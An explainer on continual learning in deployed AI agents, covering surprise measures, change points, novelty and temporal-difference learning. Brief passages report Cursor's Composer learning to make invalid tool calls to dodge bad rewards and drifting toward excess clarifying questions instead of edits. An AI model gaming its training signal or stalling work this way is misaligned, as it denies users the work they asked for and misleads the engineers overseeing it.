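# Learning from surprise in AI agents that keep learning after deployment

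## What it means for a deployed agent to learn from surprise

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes actions, observes what follows, and chooses its next action based on what it has observed so far. A chess program is an agent, and so is a chatbot that can run commands on a computer. Engineers usually train an agent on many examples or practice runs, then deploy it, or put it to use, with its internal settings fixed. Some agents, though, keep changing while people use them. Researchers call this continual learning, which also aims to preserve the agent's earlier knowledge. Much of this learning happens when the agent predicts one thing and then observes another.

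### The loop of prediction and correction

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes in general terms how an agent interacts with its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. All the actions and observations so far make up the agent's history. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given that history. The paper's running example is an agent that forecasts the next day's average electricity price. Its observations include current prices, the weather and the state of the power plants, and its action is the forecast. A day later the agent observes the actual price, and the difference between the forecast and that price is the prediction error.

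The full loop is to predict, act, observe, compare and update. The last step makes the agent a learner. Another example from Kumar and colleagues shows one way to update. An agent tosses coins whose bias it does not know, and it starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. For each coin it keeps two counts, both starting at 1. Heads adds one to the first count and tails adds one to the second. The predicted chance of heads is the first count divided by the sum of both, which is 1/2 before any toss. If the first toss lands heads, the counts become 2 and 1, and the prediction rises to 2/3.

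Write *p* for the old prediction, *o* for the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and *n* for the sum of the two counts before the toss. A line of algebra turns the counting rule into this:

new prediction = *p* + (*o* − *p*) / (*n* + 1)

The term *o* − *p* is the prediction error. The agent adds a fraction of this error to its estimate, and the fraction shrinks as the number of tosses grows.

That shrinking is exactly right for a coin that never changes, but wrong if somebody swaps the coin. Suppose the agent has seen 49 heads and 49 tails, and the coin is then replaced with one that always lands heads. The first toss of the new coin moves the prediction from 0.5 to about 0.505, and after a hundred heads in a row it is still only 0.75. An agent whose environment may change needs another way to set the size of its steps. Researchers have proposed several, along with several formulas for how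 surprising an observation is.

### When the world stops matching the training

The swapped coin is a small example of distribution shift. An agent's training distribution is the range and frequency of inputs it saw in training before deployment. Distribution shift happens when the inputs, or the world behind them, change and no longer match that training.

This happens often in factories. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that use sensor data to predict when machines need maintenance. The study used records from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration produces data unlike the old, but older configurations stay in production, so the model has to handle both. The machines produce so much data that keeping every sensor reading and retraining on all of them is often infeasible.

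Where the data do fit, periodic retraining is the common remedy. Kumar and colleagues imagine an electricity forecaster whose engineers train a new network from scratch at the end of each month, using the last twelve months of data, and throw the old one away. This roughly keeps up with the market, but it wastes the computation used to train the earlier networks, and the forecaster can never learn a skill that requires more than a year of data.

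Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think that even extensive training in advance would not remove the need to keep learning after deployment. (Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards.) They call their reason the big world hypothesis: no agent comes close to matching the complexity of the world around it. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this obvious, since the world contains many other agents. Every agent therefore has to work with severe approximations. The most useful approximation fits the part of the world where the agent is, so it stops fitting when the agent moves on. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that an agent with limited room for information can gain from adapting forever, even if the environment's statistics never change.

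Their interviewer reasonably objected that the newest self-driving car companies train largely in simulation, do some further training for the real road, and seem to do well. Javed replied that the engineers must have fixed the simulation several times after finding where it differed from reality. On his account, the engineers used reality to correct the system. That seems right, but it means that even if approximations need constant correction, the hypothesis alone doesn't show whether the agent or its engineers should make the corrections. The argument for never freezing a deployed agent depends on the answer.

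*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) also gives a mathematical version of this idea. It treats the agent as part of the same computation that runs its environment. One example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that all follow one local rule, where a finite patch of cells can carry out its own computation. An agent inside such a world is always smaller than the world, however much capacity its designers add. The agent's goal is called interactivity. The experiments measure this as how much lower the agent's prediction error is than that of a baseline agent that has stopped learning. Any agent that stops learning does worse at this goal than it could.

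Some of that result comes from the choice of goal. Interactivity rewards an agent for seeking out experiences that only further learning makes predictable, so a frozen agent is bound to score poorly. The experimental finding is harder to attribute to the goal, and it suggests that an agent that needs to keep learning may not be able to. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind nearly all current AI, struggled to sustain their interactivity, whereas simpler deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

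### What an update can change

Systems that run on a large language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to generate more) can be updated in different places. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), distinguish levels of continual learning by where the change is made.

At the first level, CL1, only the context (the text the model can read during one session) changes. If a user tells a chatbot that it guessed the wrong file, the correction stays in the conversation and affects later answers, but it is lost when the session ends.

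CL2 adds an external store that the system can write to and read from in later sessions, so it can keep a note of a failed expectation without changing the model itself. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) describes one way to do this. After an agent attempts a task, a language model receives the record of the attempt, with one set of instructions for successes and another for failures. For a success, it must first work out why the attempt succeeded and then write at most three memory items, each with one to three sentences of practical advice, leaving out names and values specific to that task.

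CL3 changes the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. It includes test-time training, in which a deployed model changes some of its parameters while processing inputs, and methods that alter the network's architecture. The new parameters last across sessions and can affect everything the model does. Engineers can limit this effect by putting new learning into separate modules and freezing the old ones, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, identifies two drawbacks. The system must then pick the right module for each situation, and a frozen module cannot improve through further training. One system can combine several levels.

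By late 2026 the first two levels were ordinary features of consumer products. ChatGPT began to draw on more of its users' past chats in April 2025, and in March 2026 Google released a tool for moving memories from other assistants into its Gemini assistant (Gaertner, 2026, *A Durable Synthesis of You*). Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*.

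Does any of this count as learning? When an interviewer mentioned memories and learning in context, Sutton answered that the weights (parameters) never change. Dobson (2026), in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, is also sceptical, because chatbot memory puts summaries of earlier conversations back into the context, which gives an appearance of continuity while the model stays the same. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) offers a test that seems better because it concerns behaviour, regardless of where the change is stored. Under this test, a gain from experience should survive delay and interference, remain open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to tasks beyond the remembered ones.

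Stored notes can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports an experiment in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Notes can also do harm when they are applied too broadly. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents revised their written skills as they worked through a stream of tasks. When a revision applied to every kind of task, 6 of the 12 that the system accepted were harmful. When each revision applied only to its own family of tasks, none of 63 was harmful, but these agents received the correct family label for each task. With labels, they averaged 0.848 over the stream, against 0.793 for agents whose skills never changed. When the system had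 to learn to identify the family itself, the average fell to 0.810.

The third level is rarer. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as under research, and Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (October 2026) describes deployed language models as still largely static. The work behind that post, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), proposes a separate phase in which the model moves knowledge from its context into slowly changing parameters and then trains on material it generated.

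But at least one widely used product already does something at this level. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests edits as programmers type, and it has trained the model behind Tab on users' reactions to those suggestions. It needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The company gathers billions of tokens (small chunks of text) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and can release the result about every five hours. Since an update may make the model worse, each one has to pass a set of tests first. This is still quite different from an individual agent learning from its own mistakes, because the reward signal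 is noisy, progress takes large batches of data, and one user's bad experience has almost no effect on the model.

### Why surprise is hard to act on

An agent often can't tell what a prediction error means, although everything so far has assumed that it can. Predictions fail most where the agent's model of the world is poorest, which tends to be on inputs unlike its training data. To learn the right thing from a failure, the agent has to work out the cause, which could be a permanent change in the world, a freak observation, or a broken sensor. It has to judge this with the same model that just failed.

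A hypothetical robot is trained to pick up dry objects with a gripper. After deployment, some of the objects are wet, but wet and dry objects look the same in its camera images. One day, a grip that has held thousands of times slips. The robot registers a large prediction error, but the error itself does not show that water was the cause.

An agent can also learn bad behavior when it gets no signal that it made an error. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and Cursor's engineers at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Invalid calls therefore never earned a bad reward, and Composer learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

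An agent that receives its errors can still learn badly from them. One way is forgetting, which is a loss of performance on earlier inputs caused by learning from later ones. For example, someone who switches to a keyboard with a different layout may stumble over the old one a month later. Kumar and colleagues point out that losing information is not catastrophic if it never becomes relevant again, and the typist is no worse off if the old keyboard has been thrown away. Forgetting did matter at Bosch, because the old configurations were still running.

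Drift is a gradual, unintended change in an agent's behaviour or goals that its own updates cause. Composer, for example, was rewarded partly for the edits it made and received no penalty for code it had not written, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of edits fell until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. Drift also complicates safety testing, because the agent may have changed since it was tested before release.

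Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often one is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of rain on ten days, when it rains on only six of them, is badly calibrated. Poor calibration harms a learner's updates as well as its forecasts, because confidence often determines the size of the next update. The coin-tossing agent barely changed its estimate after the swap because its counts had made it very confident about the old coin.

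Evidence on this comes from proofs, controlled experiments, industrial records and live products. A proof like the one by Lewandowski and colleagues covers every agent that fits its assumptions, but real agents may not fit them. In simulated worlds and laboratory experiments on neural networks, researchers can isolate causes by controlling what changes and when, although *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) criticises the existing artificial environments for unnatural distribution shifts. Industrial records contain real shifts. On the Bosch data, Feuerriegel found cost-related indicators more than 40 percent lower with continual learning methods than with the alternatives, though the data came from one company's machines. Reports from live products involve real users. In its own comparison, Cursor found that Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often after training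 on user feedback, and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, but a figure for a whole product can't show which part of the learning was responsible.

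## Measures of surprise and how far a learner should update

The coin-tossing agent adapted slowly because its step size depended only on how many tosses it had seen. A better rule would also depend on how surprising each toss was, which requires a formula for surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 such formulas and sorts them into four categories. Prediction surprise measures the mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Information gain surprise measures how much an observation changes the agent's belief. Confidence-corrected surprise also accounts for how sure the agent was. Change-point detection surprise measures how likely it is that the environment has just changed.

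### Four formulas

One formula from each category is enough to show the differences, and all four use the same ingredients. Let θ stand for the unknown quantity behind the data, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. The agent's belief after *t* observations, π<sub>t</sub>(θ), is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Its belief before any data, the prior, is π<sub>0</sub>(θ). If *y* is the new observation and P(*y*|θ) is its probability for a given θ, then the probability that the agent gave to *y* is an average over its belief:

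P(*y*; π<sub>t</sub>) = ∫ P(*y*|θ) π<sub>t</sub>(θ) dθ

**Shannon surprise** is the negative logarithm of this probability:

S<sub>Shannon</sub> = −ln P(*y*; π<sub>t</sub>)

Shannon surprise is 0.69 for an event with probability 1/2 and 6.9 for an event with probability 1/1000. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mutual Information Surprise* that when an agent's predictions follow a bell curve, Shannon surprise grows with the square of the prediction error.

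Improbable events often surprise no one. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2018), in *Balancing New against Old Information*, give the example of parking at a shopping mall next to a green BMW X3 with a 5 in its licence plate. This event is very unlikely, but it doesn't surprise the driver, who had no particular expectation about the neighbouring car.

**Bayesian surprise** measures how far the belief moves:

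S<sub>Bayes</sub> = D<sub>KL</sub>[π<sub>t</sub> ‖ π<sub>t+1</sub>] = ∫ π<sub>t</sub>(θ) ln( π<sub>t</sub>(θ) / π<sub>t+1</sub>(θ) ) dθ

Here π<sub>t+1</sub> is the agent's belief after it updates on *y* by Bayes' rule. D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. Faraji and colleagues put the old belief first, as here, while Wang and colleagues put the new one first, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

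Bayesian surprise shrinks as data accumulate. Wang and colleagues object that this makes an agent resistant to changing its beliefs. They cite the J particle, which had an unusually long lifetime for its class. A single such observation would hardly change a belief based on a long record of other particles, so its Bayesian surprise would be tiny.

**Confidence-corrected surprise**, which Faraji and colleagues proposed, replaces the updated belief with that of a newcomer:

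S<sub>CC</sub> = D<sub>KL</sub>[π<sub>t</sub> ‖ p̂<sub>y</sub>]

The term p̂<sub>y</sub>(θ) is the belief an agent would form from *y* alone if it started with every value of θ equally likely. Faraji and colleagues wanted a measure by which an improbable event is more surprising to an agent that holds its belief more firmly.

**Bayes factor surprise** comes from Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*. It is a ratio:

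S<sub>BF</sub> = P(*y*; π<sub>0</sub>) / P(*y*; π<sub>t</sub>)

One measure of surprise is the ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of the observation if the world has just changed and the old data have become useless, and the denominator is its probability if nothing has changed. A ratio above 1 is evidence of a change.

To see how much the four measures differ, suppose the coin-tossing agent sees heads, either on its first toss or after 49 heads and 49 tails.

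| Measure | What it captures | Heads on the first toss | Heads after 49 heads and 49 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | How improbable the observation was | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bayesian | How far the belief moved | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Confidence-corrected | How far the belief lies from what the observation alone suggests | 0.31 | 1.59 |
| Bayes factor | How much better a fresh start predicts the observation | 1 | 1 |

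The confidence-corrected figure of 1.59 is a little odd, because nothing unusual happened on that toss and tails would have scored the same. Much of the figure reflects the agent's confidence, so a high value doesn't by itself mean that the belief is wrong.

Some of the measures are hard to tell apart in an experiment. If the prior makes every observation equally likely, the numerator of the Bayes factor is constant, so the ratio ranks observations in the same order as Shannon surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures indistinguishable when one always rises with the other, because both then explain any brain signal or behaviour equally well.

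### From surprise to a rate of learning

Liakoni and colleagues' ratio comes from working out how an ideal learner should update in a world that may change. They assume that at each step θ has a probability *p* of being replaced by a fresh draw from the prior, and otherwise stays the same. In their example, a friend walks from her office to a coffee shop every day. Her arrival time varies a little around a stable average until a new bridge opens, after which she arrives earlier.

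When an observation *y* arrives, the learner has two explanations for it. The probability that a change happened and produced *y* is *p* × P(*y*; π<sub>0</sub>). The probability that nothing changed and *y* came anyway is (1 − *p*) × P(*y*; π<sub>t</sub>). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a change, given *y*, is the first divided by the sum of both:

γ = *p* P(*y*; π<sub>0</sub>) / [ *p* P(*y*; π<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − *p*) P(*y*; π<sub>t</sub>) ]

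Now divide top and bottom by (1 − *p*) P(*y*; π<sub>t</sub>), and write *m* for *p*/(1 − *p*) and *S* for the Bayes factor surprise:

γ = *mS* / (1 + *mS*)

The new belief is a mixture of two beliefs with γ as the weight:

new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief updated with *y*) + γ × (prior updated with *y* alone)

γ acts as a learning rate. When γ is 0, the learner adds *y* to everything it has learned, and when γ is 1, it discards all earlier data and starts again from *y*.

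With *p* = 0.05, *m* is about 0.053. An observation with *S* = 1 gives a rate of 0.05, which is the chance of a change before taking the observation into account. *S* = 19 gives a rate of 0.5, and *S* = 100 gives about 0.84. A surprise of 100 arises, for example, when the old belief gave the observation a chance of 1 in 1000 and the prior gives it 1 in 10. If changes were ten times rarer, the same surprise would give a rate of about 0.33. The learner therefore needs some idea of how often its world changes before it can turn surprise into an update.

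If the agent starts using this rule with *p* = 0.05 just before the coin is swapped, it predicts heads with probability 0.85 after ten heads from the new coin. The simple counting agent has reached only 0.55 by then.

No toss in that run is surprising by this measure, since *S* never rises above 1. Heads had a chance of one half even under the prior. The agent still adapts because at every toss it keeps a little weight on the possibility that the coin has just changed. Those possibilities predict the following heads better than the old belief does, so their weight grows. When observations carry more detail than a coin toss, as arrival times do, a single observation can be enough for the agent to adapt.

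The exact rule needs memory that grows without limit, because the mixture gains a component with every observation. Liakoni and colleagues derived three approximations that need only a fixed amount of memory and keep the same formula for the rate. In their simulations, these estimated the hidden quantity better than other approximate methods and about as well as some more computationally demanding ones. One of the three averages the logarithms of the two beliefs, which keeps the result in a simple form. Only simulations support the claim that its answers stay close to the exact ones, except in the trivial cases where *p* is 0 or 1.

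### Change points and outliers

The derivation assumes that a change lasts. A change point is when the rules producing the data change and stay changed. An outlier is a single odd observation that carries no lasting information about the world, such as a reading from a sensor that glitched once.

Suppose the world never changes, but each observation has a chance *p* of being a glitch, with glitches spread as widely as the prior predictions were. The algebra is the same as before, except that γ is now the probability that *y* is a glitch. The update is very different:

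new belief = (1 − γ) × (old belief updated with *y*) + γ × (old belief, unchanged)

With *p* = 0.05 and *S* = 100 as before, a learner in a world with change points puts 84 percent of the weight on starting over. In a world with glitches, it puts the same weight on ignoring what it just saw, even though the observation and the surprise are identical.

*Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) tested whether people make this distinction. Its 39 participants played a game in which a hidden cannon at the centre of a circle fired balls outwards, and the player placed a shield on the circle to block the next one. In the change-point condition, the cannon's aim stayed fixed except for a 14 percent chance per shot of jumping to a random direction. In the outlier condition, the aim drifted slowly, and 14 percent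 of the balls landed anywhere on the circle regardless of where the cannon pointed. Each person played 240 shots in each condition. The prediction error was the distance between the shield and the ball, and the update was the distance the player then moved the shield.

Other things being equal, players corrected 0.58 of each error. They learned much more from surprising balls in the change-point condition and much less from them in the outlier condition, and the coefficient for this difference was 0.71 (*p* = 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>). Because these effects were in opposite directions, surprise had almost no overall effect on the fraction corrected (a coefficient of 0.03, *p* = 0.43), and pooling the two conditions might have hidden its influence.

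The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The P300, a response seen here about 300 to 700 milliseconds after the ball appeared, was larger after both kinds of rare event. A larger P300 predicted more learning in one condition and less in the other, and no signal they found tracked learning in the same way across both. This fits a two-stage process in which the brain first registers surprise and only later determines how to respond.

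Still, the players had a big advantage over most deployed agents. Before each condition, they were told how the cannon behaved and practised with it visible, so they knew which kind of surprise to expect. The experiment shows that people can use such knowledge, but not how a learner would acquire it.

A learner can collect more data before deciding whether a surprising measurement is an anomaly. Wang and colleagues describe a sampling method that takes more measurements near any surprising one. If the new measurements keep being surprising, the method accepts them all, but if an ordinary one turns up first, it discards the surprising ones as anomalies. The gripper robot that lost its hold on a wet object could do something similar by trying the grip again, though it would drop a few more objects.

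### Surprise and novelty

Novelty depends on how rarely an agent has met a situation, while surprise depends on what it expected to happen next. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi et al., 2021) separates them with the example of a fridge that has been sent away for repair. If you knew it was going, the kitchen without it is novel but not surprising.

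In their experiment there were 11 situations, or states, and they defined the novelty of a state *s* at time *t* as

N(*s*) = −ln [ (C<sub>s</sub> + 1) / (*t* + 11) ]

where C<sub>s</sub> is the number of times the person has met *s* so far. A state met 5 times in 5 steps has a novelty of about 1, and a state met 5 times in 500 steps has a novelty of about 4.4. For surprise they used the Bayes factor, which in this setting is a constant divided by the probability that the person gave to the next state, given the present state and the chosen action.

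Twelve people took part. Each state was an image on a screen with four disks below it, and clicking a disk led to another image. Seven of the states formed a path to a goal image and three were traps. The participants got no feedback on whether they were getting closer. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 actions to reach the goal, but the participants needed 118 on average the first time and fewer than 20 on later rounds. After the fifth round the researchers swapped two of the images without warning, and the next search took 68 actions on average.

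Xu and colleagues then fitted 13 models to the participants' choices. In the best-fitting model, novelty acted as a reward that drew people towards rarely seen images, while surprise determined how fast they learned. The learning rate was 0.06 after an expected transition and more than eight times as high after a very surprising one. On the first search, this model predicted 51 percent of individual choices, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Models in which people sought out surprise predicted at most 46 percent.

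In the same model, people chose actions mostly by their learned values (temporal-difference learning, the subject of the next section). They used their knowledge of which action led where mainly to detect surprises, and rarely to plan ahead. This suggests that an agent could benefit from a predictive model of its world even if it never uses that model to plan.

The study used a small sample of 12 people. The researchers checked by simulation that 12 were enough to tell the candidate models apart, but simulation can't show how well these 12 represent everyone else. The maze also suited novelty seekers, because the images people had seen least were nearest the goal.

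### Noise that no learner can predict

Engineers sometimes use surprise as a reward as well as a guide to the learning rate. An internal reward for surprising observations encourages an agent to explore when external rewards are rare. However, an agent that finds a source of pure randomness, such as a television showing static, can keep earning this reward forever without learning anything. This is known as the noisy TV problem.

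Every roll of a fair die has a Shannon surprise of ln 6, or about 1.79, however many rolls the agent has seen, but Bayesian surprise falls towards zero as the agent becomes sure that the die is fair. An agent rewarded for information gain should therefore lose interest in the die. Simulated agents of this kind do lose interest in randomness, according to *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Agents that seek surprise or novelty stay attracted to it.

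The same study tested people in a larger maze of images with a random region. One action led into this region of 50 images, where two of the three actions led to another of the 50 at random and the third always led back out. Participants knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and had to find a goal five times. In practice, each participant could reach only one goal, because the chance of reaching either of the others was around one in a hundred million.

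The researchers analysed data from 57 people. Those whose reachable goal paid 2 francs kept returning to the random region in search of something better, and their searches got no shorter from the second round to the fifth. Some of those who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept exploring there, though they had nothing to gain. Not knowing the route doesn't seem to explain this, because when participants drew a map afterwards, at least 75 percent of them correctly drew each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal.

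Novelty seeking again explained the choices best, followed by information gain. This makes sense in this maze because visits to the random region are spread over 50 images, so each image stays rare for a long time. Novelty seekers therefore also get stuck on noise when it is varied enough.

### Mutual information surprise

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that might avoid the trap. They have in mind machines such as automated laboratories, which choose an input *x* (the settings of an experiment) and observe an output *y* (the result). The mutual information between the two is

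I(*x*; *y*) = H(*y*) − H(*y*|*x*)

where H(*y*) is the entropy of *y*, meaning its average Shannon surprise, and H(*y*|*x*) is the entropy that remains once *x* is known. If the output is pure noise, knowing the input does not help and the mutual information is zero. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimated value, Î, when *m* new observations join *n* old ones:

MIS = Î<sub>n+m</sub> − Î<sub>n</sub>

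A large positive value is meant to show that the new data improved the machine's understanding, and a value near or below zero that they added little or did damage. Because the measure needs at least two new observations, a single outlier can't trigger it. The machine reacts when MIS falls outside these limits:

ln(*m* + *n*) − ln *n* ± √(2*m* ln(2/ρ)) × ln(*m* + *n*) / (*m* + *n*)

where ρ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the limits are about −0.25 and 0.62. Depending on which entropy changed most, the machine then explores more or less widely, or splits its data into old and new, continues with both versions for a time and later drops one.

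Wang and colleagues tested MIS on a simple function, the remainder when *x* is divided by 10. MIS fell below its lower limit when they replaced new outputs with random digits, as it should, and also when the machine sampled the same point a hundred times. It stayed within its limits when new inputs came from a wider range and followed the old rule. Shannon and Bayesian surprise fluctuated in most of these tests, but some of that may be due to the model the researchers used to compute them, which fits smooth curves, whereas this function drops from 9 to 0 at every multiple of 10.

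They also simulated a map of air pollution in which pollutants moved and new sources appeared. Adding their reaction policy to four sampling strategies cut the average error by 24 to 76 percent, in the best case from 6.64 to 1.60. The original strategies still did worse when they could take 25 measurements per time step instead of 10. This is good evidence for the whole policy but weaker evidence for the measure itself, because the policy also discards stale data, which the original strategies could not do. The one rival that also discarded old data did very badly, with errors between 14.78 and 75.63. However, it discarded data whenever the joint likelihood of recent observations fell below 0.1, which could happen after just four ordinary observations with a likelihood of one half each. The researchers did not test Bayes factor surprise or confidence-corrected surprise, although both were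 designed to overcome the stubbornness they object to.

None of the simulations tested the noisy TV problem, because no agent earned a reward for surprise. There is also reason to doubt that the measure would pass such a test. Wang and colleagues estimate entropy by counting how often each value occurs. If every input and every output in the sample is different, the estimated entropies of *x*, of *y* and of the pair all equal ln *n*, and so does the estimated mutual information, whether *y* depends on *x* or is pure noise. The limits above were derived for this situation, where the possible values far outnumber the observations. The test with random digits worked because there were only ten possible outputs and more than a hundred samples. On a screen of static that never repeats, the estimate would grow at exactly the rate the formula predicts, so the measure would not steer an agent away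 from the static.

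## Temporal-difference learning: surprise as a correction to estimated value

The formulas in the previous section can measure surprise at any observation. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a central method of reinforcement learning, measures only how much better or worse things are going than the agent estimated. The idea grew out of experiments on animals.

### Blocking and the Rescorla–Wagner rule

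In classical conditioning, an animal meets a neutral cue, such as a tone, shortly before something that matters to it, such as food. After enough pairings, it responds to the cue alone. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the late 1960s disproved psychologists' early assumption that closeness in time and the order of events were enough to produce this learning. If a rat has fully learned that a tone predicts an outcome, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light, even though the outcome follows it every time. This effect is called blocking.

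In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains it. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict* gives a slightly simplified version:

r̂ = Σ<sub>d</sub> w<sub>d</sub> x<sub>d</sub>

change in w<sub>d</sub> = α x<sub>d</sub> (r − r̂)

Here x<sub>d</sub> is 1 if cue *d* is present and 0 otherwise, w<sub>d</sub> is the cue's strength, r̂ is the predicted reward, r is the actual reward, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Once the tone has a strength of 1, the tone and light together predict a reward of 1 + 0 = 1. The actual reward is also 1, so the error is zero and the light's strength stays at zero.

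The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when the animal has never missed a reward. If the tone and the light are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, and are then presented together with the usual single reward, the prediction is 2, the error is −1, and both strengths fall. Animals do respond less to each cue after this treatment.

### The temporal-difference error

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats each trial as a single moment. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to sequences of events. Their method estimates the value of each state *s*, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

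V(s) = E[ r<sub>t</sub> + γ r<sub>t+1</sub> + γ² r<sub>t+2</sub> + … ]

E is the average over everything that might happen, and r<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the γ in the previous section. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later.

The agent can't wait for this sum to finish before it learns. But the value of a state should equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. So whenever the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s′* and receives reward *r*, it can compare its own estimates:

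δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This δ is the TD error. The simplest algorithm, TD(0), then makes the update

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The coin-tossing agent corrected its prediction in the same way, but it compared the prediction with the actual result of the toss, while a TD learner compares its estimate with a target that is partly another estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping. If γ is 0, the target is just the immediate reward, and TD learning reduces to the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

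Take a chain in which state A always leads to state B, and B leads to a reward of 1 and the end of the episode. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0.9. Suppose that the agent has learned them, and that the reward then disappears for good. With a step size of 0.5, this happens:

| Pass | Error at A | Error at B | V(A) afterwards | V(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | – | – | 0.9 | 1 |
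| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.45 | −0.5 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.34 | −0.125 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

On the first pass, the error at A is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, because the agent still has its old estimate for B. It then reaches B, finds no reward, and halves V(B). On the second pass, the lower V(B) produces an error at A of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45. The correction moves back one state per pass, so in a corridor of ten states, the value of the first would not begin to fall until the tenth pass. Until then, the agent would keep setting off towards a reward that no longer exists.

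### Eligibility traces

An eligibility trace shortens the delay. For each state, the agent keeps a number, the trace, that records how recently it was there. At every step it multiplies all the traces by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the current state's trace. It then changes the value of every state by αδ times that state's trace. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0) again.

With λ = 0.5, A's trace has faded to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 by the time the agent reaches B. The error of −1 at B therefore lowers V(A) by 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, to 0.675, on the first pass. TD(0) needed two passes to reach that value. With λ = 1, V(A) would fall to 0.45 on the first pass.

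The trace spreads blame by recency, though, so any state the agent passed through just before a bad outcome is partly blamed, even if it did not contribute to that outcome.

### What the error leaves out

TD error is about reward, so a startling event that leaves value unchanged produces no error. If the reward at B changed from an apple to an equally good pear, δ would be zero, however high the Shannon surprise. The gripper robot from the first section would learn from a wet object that slipped and made it miss a reward, but if it noticed the object was wet and managed to hold on, it would learn nothing from the TD error, even though the water would have been a useful warning.

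A learned model of the world has a different kind of error. Such a model might store T(s′|s), the estimated probability that state *s* leads to state *s′*. After each transition, the agent can move the estimate for the state that followed towards 1 and the estimates for all other states towards 0. This model treats the apple and the pear as different outcomes, so the switch produces a large error.

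With a model, the agent also doesn't need to revisit A. As soon as it has lowered V(B) to 0.5, it can calculate that V(A) should be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. But to build the model, the agent has to learn a great deal about the world that may never affect its rewards. Some agents could use both a model and temporal-difference learning, as people seemed to do in the image maze of Xu and colleagues.

TD(0) with a fixed step size also responds the same way to an outlier and a change point. In the example, one missing reward halves V(B), whether the reward has gone forever or somebody forgot to refill the dispenser. *Learning to predict* describes a version that tracks the agent's uncertainty about each cue. For a single cue, the step size becomes *v*/(*v* + σ²), where *v* is the uncertainty about the cue's strength and σ² is the noise in the rewards. This explains why animals are slow to learn about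 a cue they have often met without consequence. Each exposure reduced the uncertainty, and therefore the step size, even though no reward was mispredicted. In its basic form, though, this version adapts to a change as slowly as the coin-tossing agent.

### When wrong estimates feed on each other

Given enough experience, TD learning converges on the correct values if the agent stores a separate value for every state and its environment stays fixed. After the environment changes, though, the agent corrects its old estimates using targets built from other old estimates.

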